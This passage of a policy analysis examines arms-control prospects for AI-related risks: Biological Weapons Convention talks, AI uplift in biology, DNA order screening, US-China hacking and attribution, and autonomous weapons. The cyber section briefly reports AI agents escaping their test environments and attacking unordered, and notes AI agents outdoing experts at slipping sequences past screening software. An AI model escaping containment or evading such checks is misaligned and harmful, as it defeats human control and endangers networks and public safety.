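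Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group has also had to deal with a dispute over Article X, which promises members, in return for giving up biological weapons, the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some members, including Iran, see sanctions and refused export licences as breaches of that promise, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what is safe to sell. Nearly every country belongs to the Convention, which had 189 members in 2025 according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), and any one member can block a decision. In December 2024, Russia blocked a plan for a special conference to adopt the parts of the group's package closest to agreement.

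Delegates have still advanced the draft, from agreement on about half of it in December 2025 to formal or informal agreement on 93.5 per cent by the end of the session of 17–21 August 2026. That figure overstates the progress, because members may abandon any agreed passage if the whole fails, and the remainder includes the hardest points. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists disputes over whether verification measures could be legally binding, whether the new bodies must decide by consensus, what powers the annual meeting should have, and how to treat sanctions. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, but in August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding".

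Even if members agreed to the whole draft, it would not create inspectors. It would set up one body to review scientific developments, another to help members cooperate on peaceful biology, and a further working group to discuss verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". As of 5 December 2026, the current group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December. The annual meeting on 14–16 December is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which may have little to adopt if the group fails. Some delegates already talk of turning to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

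Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks critics who call the Convention weak overlook that biological weapons have not spread the way many people feared fifty years ago. He gives the treaty much of the credit. The record fits his view, but it would look much the same if most governments had found the weapons unattractive. The Soviet case is a reason not to rely on either explanation, because neither the treaty nor the weapons' drawbacks restrained Moscow.

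### An American offer to verify by AI

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a striking change for a country that had resisted verification since 2001, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". But Trump spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on it, and Washington published no plan.

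Details of the proposal were supposed to come in Geneva on 15 December, when Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. According to The Trench, DiNanno suggested that AI could help members fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would test such a system and keep members' confidence in it, the speakers avoided the question. The United States had submitted no working paper on the proposal to the previous week's session.

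Nobody has said what data the AI verification system would use, who would run it, or what would follow an alarm. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* makes the basic objection that AI cannot create a verification regime to which the members have not agreed. Software could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers and purchases, and might notice a gap that a human analyst would miss. But the declarations are voluntary, so a government could leave out a secret programme, and nobody could follow up an alarm without a right to visit. American doubts in August about binding measures concern that right.

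Fluegel thinks the value of the speech was political, because it gave diplomats a chance to draw a reluctant White House into the talks. He warned in December 2025 that diplomats were already losing that chance, and nothing at the August session suggested he was wrong.

### What AI adds

The clearest advance so far is the design of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. King and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that 16 of the roughly 300 AI-written genomes they tested produced working viruses. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* says some differ so much from known phages that they would count as new species. These results show that AI can design a working virus. They give little idea of how well it could design one that infects people, because the models' developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. Viruses that infect people also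 usually have larger genomes, and no quick test can measure their effects on the body.

Chatbots help people with no training do computer-based biology tasks that only specialists could do before. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of questions relevant to biological security. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate and beat experts on some of the tasks. The study covered 57 novices, according to the table of earlier trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

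Laboratory work has gone differently. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. For eight weeks, they attempted basic laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of work with viruses (METR 2026). About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the models gave no significant advantage overall but showed some signs of modest help, since AI users finished some tasks earlier or in fewer attempts. Because so few people in either group completed all three tasks, the trial could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

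The contrast arises partly because laboratory skill comes from practice, which no chatbot can supply. But SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models can correct this fault, so the reassuring result may not last.

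The newest published test is much weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam, the company's new model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. Reviewers scored the written plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but it says that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's unusual score distorted it. By this comparison, releasing Beam adds no danger if a Chinese model already gives the same help. A company in China could reason the same way about Beam, so each release can look harmless while the general level of help keeps rising.

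People with some training may be a bigger worry than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with university-level biology may gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can tell a good answer from a bad one. The trials provide the least evidence about these people, since most recruited beginners.

### People with no reason to hold back

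Lewis, who writes on technology for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, doubts that any of this changes much. He argues that biological weapons have always been easy to make and hard to use, because they are unpredictable and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. AI makes it easier to design more sophisticated weapons, but in his view it doesn't change those disincentives or the practical difficulties of an attack. As evidence, he says that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car.

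Lewis's history leaves out some attacks. Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and in 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory. But Lewis is right that such attacks are rare, and his argument is sound for governments. An AI-designed epidemic would still spread back to the country that released it, threatening its cities, its economy and its government's survival. AI might weaken his point slightly if it helped a state secretly develop a vaccine along with the virus.

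The people who worry most about AI and viruses have terrorists in mind rather than states. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed a letter to Congress warning that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from "bad actors". Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the White House homeland security adviser under President Biden, makes the same case in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Dnes.bg's *Изкуственият интелект променя биологичните оръжия* summarises in Bulgarian. She imagines a terrorist group with minimal skills that uses an AI model stripped of its safeguards and pays commercial laboratories to do the work. Threatening nuclear retaliation does not deter such a group, she argues. The risk of the virus infecting its own members does not deter a group that hopes for the end of the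 world or does not care whether those members die.

The disincentives Lewis describes apply to governments but hardly at all to people like these. The practical difficulties he describes apply to everyone, and the 2025 laboratory trial supports him on that point, since nearly all the novices failed with or without AI. The disagreement is about how fast those difficulties will shrink, and for whom. A trained biologist who wants to cause an epidemic needs much less help than a novice, and the 2001 letters suggest that such a person can exist. Few people are both able and willing to do it, but with a contagious virus one success might be enough.

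As in the model, such a group gives the two rival governments less reason for restraint and more reason to help each other. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also deals in large part with detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and responding quickly, none of which requires a rival's consent.

### Screening orders for DNA

One way to stop a small group is to monitor what it buys. A digital genome can't infect anyone until someone makes the physical DNA, and many laboratories order their DNA from companies. These suppliers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse the sale.

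Until recently, DNA suppliers in the United States screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. Government testers will try to fool the screening software. The rules also cover new machines that make DNA in the laboratory, which must refuse any job the software has not cleared. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the system workable but points out that it does not cover private laboratories or individuals, and that a later president could revise it. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for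 screening. Two bills in Congress could extend the screening requirement to the whole market.

Rivals should find DNA screening easier to accept than inspection. Each government would regulate companies on its own soil, and no foreign official would enter a defence laboratory. A terrorist's virus threatens both countries, so neither gains by letting its own suppliers sell DNA to terrorists. The companies that would pay for screening also support it. The DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the June letter, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calls screening a rare point of consensus. In Stein's terms, screening is much closer to coordination than to collaboration.

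The temptation to cheat is still there, but it moves from governments to companies. A supplier that skips the checks is cheaper and quicker, and a buyer with bad intentions needs to find only one, in any country. Kyle Chan's point about lax AI models also applies to lax DNA suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the size of the American market could solve much of this without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to adopt American standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on rules of their own. The weak point is a supplier that sells only at home or outside those markets, because it has no American business to lose.

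*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a newspaper for Chinese scientists, reports other reservations among American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules do not cover the many DNA-making machines already in use, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA at all. AI may widen these gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests in which AI agents did better than the median expert at getting sequences past screening software.

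An international agreement on screening would also be difficult to verify, because verification usually works by making information public, and screening works better if its gaps stay hidden. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and they want policies to keep enough uncertainty that a criminal cannot tell which of the remaining suppliers might let an order through. Governments could still share test results privately, but Washington and Beijing would each have to trust the other with a list of weak suppliers that could also help someone exploit them.

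Screening does not make up for the lack of inspectors under the 1972 ban, because a state that wants a weapon can make its own DNA. Rivalry also obstructs milder measures than screening. Chinese and American scientists helped to write the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for researchers on avoiding the misuse of biology. At the August session in Geneva, the American delegation proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. China, which had earlier wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines, said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

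## Cyberattacks, which states fear and also carry out

No government wants foreign hackers in its networks, but most governments that can hack others do so. When American officials suspected China of breaking into federal agencies in late 2026, President Trump played it down. He told Fox News that the two countries spy on each other and that he thought the Americans were better at it, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*.

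In the small model, both states do better if both restrain themselves than if neither does. But a president who thinks his spies are better than his rival's may prefer that neither state restrain itself. If the rival also values what its spies collect more than it minds its own losses, the two states have nothing to negotiate, because each would rather put up with being hacked than give up hacking.

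### Four kinds of hacking

The answer changes with the purpose of the attack. The table puts the four questions to each kind.

| Kind of attack | Does it hurt the state behind it? | How long does the advantage last? | How likely do leaders think it is? | Could someone else do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No | Until the victim finds the intruder, which can take years | Certain, since it happens all the time | Hired hackers, usually on a government's behalf |
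| Access to power or water systems, for use in war | Only if the rival answers in kind | Until the victim finds it | Each side accuses the other of it | Terrorists might want it, but few could get it |
| Crime for money | Sometimes, since criminals also rob people at home | None, unless the state shares the takings | Certain | Yes, almost always |
| An attack by an AI system that nobody ordered | It can hit anyone, including its maker's country | None | It has happened, so far with little damage | Any company with capable AI agents |

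A government would lose something by giving up espionage even if every other state gave it up too. For instance, espionage helps states find out whether their rivals are keeping other promises.

Access for use in war means breaking into the networks that run a rival's electricity or water and then waiting. The access is useful only while it stays secret, because the victim will close it once it finds out. That makes it a poor deterrent, since threatening to use it would probably prompt the rival to look for it. The victim also can't tell whether an intruder in a power company is there to spy or to sabotage, because both require breaking in first. A government that is only spying may therefore look as if it is preparing for war. This is Jervis's security dilemma again. Both countries would be safer if neither could black out the other's cities, but each would gain by secretly keeping its access.

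Rival states come closest to sharing an aversion to cyberattacks when criminals carry them out. A gang that extorts money from hospitals benefits neither Washington nor Beijing. But a government may tolerate criminals who rob only foreigners, and some governments steal for themselves. In 2025, the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

No state gains from an attack that nobody ordered, like those by the AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026. The danger for governments is that the victim mistakes such an accident for a deliberate attack. A power company that finds an AI agent in its systems during a crisis over Taiwan would probably suspect a hostile state rather than a failed software test.

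### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

In August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains that served two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The department's announcement, quoted in Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*, says they were built by a group known as QTFY, employed by a company in Nanjing. The group's paying clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. Cybersecurity Dive reports from the court records that the targets included the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA, power companies and hospitals. Ordinary spying explains an interest in the Senate's email more easily than an interest in a power company, although the records do not show that the group sabotaged one.

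The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said that the American statement lacked evidence and accused the United States in turn. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security had announced that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Lin said the agency had also positioned itself to disrupt the centre, and that Washington had never responded. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times printed his remarks along with those of an unnamed expert, who accused hackers in the United States of stealing from Chinese chip and AI companies.

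Each country therefore accuses the other of the same things, including preparing for sabotage. China denies all the accusations against it, while Washington, if Lin is right, has not answered the charge about the time centre. Each government has reason to publicise the other's hacking and keep quiet about its own, and outsiders can't fully check either side's evidence.

The breaches that the *New York Times* reported on 4 December 2026 show AI entering this contest, but the headlines combined several separate cases. The CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse public information, and an American official told the Associated Press that the hackers took nothing classified. The suspected use of the AI tool Artex concerned an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department, according to Gulf News. Investigators had not established whether the hackers got anything especially sensitive.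 The FBI had warned about Artex on 13 November without naming any country. The CIA declined to comment on the breaches, and the FBI did not comment. A spokesman for China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "politically motivated disinformation".

Better evidence that states use AI for hacking comes from companies that have detected it. In 2025 an attacker used Anthropic's Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of its work, and Anthropic said it was confident that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that the attacker targeted about 30 companies and governments and broke into as many as four. In the same month as Anthropic's report, Google reported that hackers linked to the Russian government had used an AI model in attacks on Ukraine. These reports provide little evidence about what American agencies do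 with AI, because the companies that publish them are mostly American and have less reason to look for their own government's hackers or to announce that they have found them.

### Working out who did it

All of these accusations depend on *attribution*, or establishing who carried out an attack. The American security company FireEye explained in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that investigators never get a "smoking gun". They collect small clues over a long time, such as the software's language settings, the hours the hackers work and the kind of information they look for. A careful attacker can plant false clues, but people make mistakes, and many clues together are hard to fake.

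Tracing a cyberattack to a country does not show whether its government directed it. FireEye suspected 72 groups of working from China or for its interests. These groups probably included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company doubted that the government directed all of them equally. A state can use this uncertainty to deny responsibility for hackers it pays.

AI seems likely to make attribution harder. Investigators look for tools that only one group uses, but Artex is free to anyone. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet. The use of a Chinese tool is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese attacker. Microsoft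 has found a China-aligned group using Artex against hundreds of organisations, but this doesn't establish that the same group broke into the American agencies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in another campaign, against organisations in Taiwan, investigators could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. Investigators also use clues such as attackers' working hours, some of which may disappear when software does most of the work.

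Attribution is also slow. The Justice Department says QTFY has worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018, eight years before the seizures. Another network that the department linked to China, Raptor Train, ran for more than four years before the authorities disrupted it in 2024, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. Stein's remedy for a prisoner's dilemma requires each side to detect cheating immediately, but a state that breaks a promise not to hack can expect to benefit for years before anyone proves it.

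### The promise of 2015

The United States and China nevertheless made one such promise on 25 September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States held that every state spies for its national security, and that stealing trade secrets to help companies is different.

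The United States had put pressure on China before the summit. American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and by the summer of 2015 the administration was preparing sanctions that would have overshadowed Xi's visit. Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. Obama said in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) that the American government did not steal for commercial gain. If so, only China had to change its behaviour, and in return it avoided the sanctions. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

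Chinese hacking did fall. FireEye followed 72 groups and counted the break-ins they had under way each month, mostly at American organisations. The count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Because the decline began more than a year before the summit, FireEye concluded that the promise was only one influence among several. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private business. Public exposure and the American charges may also have made commercial hacking less attractive.

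The timing supports the case for American pressure more than FireEye's conclusion suggests. The count fell by about 30 in the fifteen months to July 2015. Lawfare puts it below ten from that autumn, which implies a further drop of about 30 within a few months. This steeper fall came while Washington was preparing sanctions and the two sides were negotiating. FireEye suspected that China was partly avoiding bad publicity during Xi's visit, but the count stayed low after he went home.

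A fall in detected break-ins may also mean that the hackers got better at hiding or moved to other targets. The security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, largely on its customers' networks.

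In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company with links to the Ministry of State Security, with stealing from firms including Siemens. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was violating its anti-hacking agreement with the US, but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically (South China Morning Post, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*).

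Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* gives two possible reasons for the relapse. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit for a change it had already planned, moving the work from noisy army units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the promise while it benefited from doing so, and lost interest once the Trump administration restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs. The Boyusec case favours the first explanation, since the alleged thefts continued after the summit until May 2017, well before the tariffs of 2018. But each explanation may be true of different hackers. Under the model, we would expect the second, because the doubter has no reason to keep holding back once the worried state stops rewarding it for doing so.

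It is harder to tell whether China broke its promise than Joyce suggested. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly little evidence of break-ins that blatantly violated the agreement, because its terms were so vague. The promise forbade theft intended to help companies, but investigators who can see what a hacker took often can't tell why. Stolen navigation technology, for example, could help an air force or a car maker. Goldsmith and Williams (2017), in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail "Norm" Against Commercial Espionage*, add that China officially counts economic security as part of national security, so almost any theft could count as permitted espionage. They doubt that the two governments ever agreed on what the words meant. A promise not to steal AI technology would have the same weakness, because both armies and companies use the technology, and the two countries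 already quarrel over Chinese firms that copy American models.

The agreement was only a political commitment, but the United States would have had the same trouble proving the intent under a treaty with the same wording.

### Norms without a treaty

Obama and Xi also welcomed a report that experts from 20 governments, including the American, Chinese and Russian ones, had finished that July. It listed eleven voluntary norms. Under one, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Under another, they should not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for wrongful attacks. Because the infrastructure norm covers damage, a state that breaks into a power company's network without yet damaging anything can argue that it has complied.

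In 2026 the United Nations opened a permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, which all 193 members may attend. It held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July. Russia and Iran want it to look for gaps in international law and develop new binding duties. The European Union and other Western powers think existing law is enough and want states to carry out what they have already agreed. In March this dispute kept members from adopting even an agenda, according to Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026). By July they had agreed on agendas for 2026 and 2027, but the argument over a treaty remained. Decisions require consensus, as they do in the talks on autonomous weapons.

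Russia wants a treaty, although seven governments, including the American and British ones, blamed it in 2018 for NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread far beyond its first victims in Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility. NAIIS, a Russian association that takes part in the forum, argues that binding duties could help to stop the spread of malicious software. Western governments suspect that Russia wants international approval for state control of information. A cynical explanation is that a treaty nobody can enforce would not constrain Russia, since it could go on denying its attacks. Voluntary norms also suit Western governments, because they leave Western intelligence agencies free to act.

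The forum could become more useful without settling this. Its members could turn the directory of official contacts it inherited into a working channel for emergencies, and its two expert groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. But states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Any one state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the blocked organisations investigate attacks or run the networks that hackers attack, so members have turned away much of the expertise they need.

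### A treaty against criminals

Governments have agreed to do more against criminals. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, seven years after Russia proposed it. Countries that join must make hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material crimes. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence, and a 24-hour network of contacts lets one country ask another to preserve data before someone deletes it.

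Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) reported 72 signatures on the opening day in Hanoi. By 25 September 2026 there were 95, and Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) gave the same figure in November. The signatories include China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, India and North Korea. Signing does not bind a state to the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and had three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* records that all three refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. The United States has not signed and says it is still reviewing the text.

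This record gives some support to the idea that rival states accept binding commitments more readily on crime than on hacking each other. On their own hacking, the great powers have produced only a political promise and some voluntary norms. On crime, China, Russia and most of Western Europe have signed a treaty that will create legal duties. The 2015 agreement likewise had no way to check compliance with its clause on commercial theft, but its section on crime set up twice-yearly meetings between ministers and a hotline for unanswered requests.

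The evidence that rival states will agree to fight criminals but not to restrain themselves is weaker than the signatures suggest. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention of 2001, an older treaty on cybercrime, but Russia and China have refused to join it, so no cybercrime treaty yet binds the United States and either of them. Perhaps the best single piece of evidence is that all three belong to the UN convention of 2000 against organised crime. The idea also fails outside cyberspace, because the superpowers agreed to limit their own missiles, which each could check. A treaty against criminals needs less checking, because a government gains little by failing to arrest a thief.

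Sometimes a state gains the thief's services. QTFY was a private company's team with government clients. When American prosecutors asked China to help stop Boyusec, they got "no meaningful response", according to Goldsmith and Williams. A state that hires hackers will be reluctant to hand them over, whatever agreements it has signed.

Critics object that the convention will help governments persecute people for their speech. It requires countries to share evidence on any "serious crime", meaning one that carries a prison sentence of at least four years. In *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, the American free-speech group FIRE points out that many countries punish speech that severely. It adds that a government requesting evidence can ask for the request to stay secret, so the person under investigation may never learn of it. FIRE also fears that governments will lengthen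 sentences to bring their critics within the treaty's reach. It cites, for example, a Malaysian bill that would punish some misleading computer-generated content with up to seven years in prison.

The four-year test already appears in the convention against organised crime. The cybercrime treaty requires supervision of investigations and lets a state refuse a request that it believes is meant to punish someone's political opinions. A British or German court could therefore turn down a request to hand over a dissident's messages. These safeguards do not protect a dissident whose data is in a country that shares the requesting government's view of him, and secrecy would make such cases hard to find. FIRE's worry is more convincing about cooperation between authoritarian states than about democracies.

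If the critics are right, the 95 signatories are not all trying to prevent the same things. A Canadian minister who signs a treaty against cybercrime wants to stop fraud and extortion, while an Iranian minister may also want to suppress bloggers.

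## Autonomous weapons, which armies also want

States hide their hacking, but many say openly that they want autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, told *The Guardian*, "We strive for full autonomy," according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. In November 2026, the week before governments met in Geneva to discuss rules for such weapons, North Korea boasted of a torpedo system that uses AI.

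Ukraine is nevertheless among the countries that support a new treaty or say they could, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*'s coverage of the conference. A country at war may want limits on everyone's weapons and still build its own until its enemy accepts the limits.

### What armies fear and what they gain

The most serious fear is that machines will escalate a crisis faster than people can intervene. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed vessels that react without orders. One vessel mistakes a turn for an attack and fires, the other fires back, and a battle is under way before any officer notices. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns of an "escalatory spiral" if states use these weapons without any shared limits.

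Commanders also have reason to fear weapons that fail unpredictably, since they cannot be sure what such a weapon will hit. Cheap autonomous weapons could also reach armed groups. According to Anews, a Turkish news channel, the UN human rights office warned before the conference that criminals and armed groups would find it increasingly easy to get weapons that target people unless states banned such weapons.

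The military gains are more immediate. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is useless once the enemy jams the signal, but a drone that finds its own target can keep going, which is probably why Russia sent the V2U into combat without the parts an operator would need to control it. Speed matters most in defence, where a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile and a gun that needs a person's approval may fire too late. Autonomy also reduces the number of soldiers needed. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, although manufacturers there expect people to keep making the decision to strike.

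Armies have reason to want weapons that attack without a human decision, because jamming can cut off a remote operator and a person may react too slowly. A strict treaty would require a person to make that decision. Most armies gave up much less under the ban on biological weapons, since they did not rely on them to win battles.

### Why the aversion is weaker than the fear of epidemics

Unlike an epidemic virus, which can spread back to the state that releases it, an autonomous weapon normally hits the enemy, and many of its errors harm civilians who live where the war is fought. Armies want weapons that hit what they aim at, so each will test its own without a treaty. In Keohane's terms this is harmony, and it gives rivals little to negotiate about.

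Escalation is different because an unwanted war would hurt both sides. But the danger comes mainly from two sets of machines reacting to each other. When only one side has them, the other side's officers can still pause. Suppose the catastrophe in the small model can happen only when both states pursue the weapons. A state that pursues them alone still gets its full 4, which is more than the 3 from mutual restraint, however large *q* is. If both pursue them, each gets 2 − 10*q*, while a state that holds back alone gets 1. At *q* = 0.05, mutual pursuit gives each state 1.5, so each pursues the weapons whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At *q* = 0.2, mutual pursuit gives each state 0, so each does better to hold back if the other pursues them, as in Chicken.

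Greater fear made mutual restraint possible in the case of a virus, but with autonomous weapons it only makes each state hope that the other will give way. If the chance of one state's machines starting a war by themselves were above 0.1, a state that pursued the weapons alone would do worse than under mutual restraint, and the two states would again be in the position of the stag hunters. No government that fields such weapons acts as though it believes the chance is that high.

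Any advantage from autonomous weapons is unlikely to last. Both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance and attack, and each can study the other's wrecked drones. A short-lived lead ought to make restraint easier, but a few months can decide a campaign, and an army that falls behind loses soldiers in the meantime.

Leaders also have better evidence of the benefits of autonomous weapons than of the danger. Their officers report every week on drones lost to jamming, losses that autonomy could reduce, while no publicly known crisis has begun because one autonomous weapon responded wrongly to another.

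A ban among states would not stop armed groups either, since they can buy small drones and computer parts commercially. Governments have tried to slow the spread of uncrewed aircraft through the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among exporters. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) finds that the rapid spread of these aircraft has severely strained the agreement. States could still help a little by not leaving autonomous weapons where armed groups can take them.

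### Who wants what

The United States and Russia both hold that the existing law of war is enough, since it already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. Before the 2026 conference, the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the weapons had "big advantages", which could reduce harm to civilians. It accepted that people should control them but wanted each state to choose how, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A rule that each state interprets for itself would not require Russia to change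 anything. Israel, which sells autonomous weapons, has voted with both countries.

Several American allies take a middle position. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey want an agreed text but prefer it to be a political commitment, RBC-Ukraine reports.

China says it could accept a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapon. Its papers to the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022 said that such a weapon must carry a lethal charge, act without any human control throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn on its own in ways that go beyond what people expected. In 2018 China also spoke of banning the use of these weapons but not their development. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

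About 100 states want a treaty soon. Many of them follow a plan, promoted by the ICRC, that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Armies could keep guns that shoot down missiles, with limits on where and how they use them.

In February 2026 governments met in Spain for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which ended in a joint declaration. According to CIGI, the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign it. The declaration was not legally binding, so legal force is not their only objection. Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw the refusal as a warning that negotiations among many states may lose touch with what armies are doing.

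In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. It drew 163 votes in favour, compared with 156 for an earlier resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The vote shows which governments want to be seen as supporting negotiations, but it created no duties, so they risked little by voting yes. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that only 76 states had backed a move to treaty negotiations by September. Of these, 70 were members of the Convention and could take part in its decisions.

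### How a definition decides who gives something up

A drone could be designed to circle until its operator approves a target, but to attack without approval if someone changes a setting. Several armies want such a drone, and whether a ban would cover it depends on the wording.

The governments' expert group in Geneva settled on a description in September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description covers whatever a system "is capable of" doing, according to United Nations transcripts. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on the weapon's intended purpose or main function. The drone in the example therefore counts as autonomous even if its owner never changes the setting. Under a test of purpose, the manufacturer could have argued that it designed the drone for use with an operator. The drone would not count as autonomous under China's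 criteria either, since the operator can call it back and it learns nothing by itself.

Probably no weapon in service has all five features in China's definition. China could therefore support a treaty banning that class without its army giving up any weapons, and so could every other state. The ban would also be of little use, except perhaps as a promise not to build such weapons in the future.

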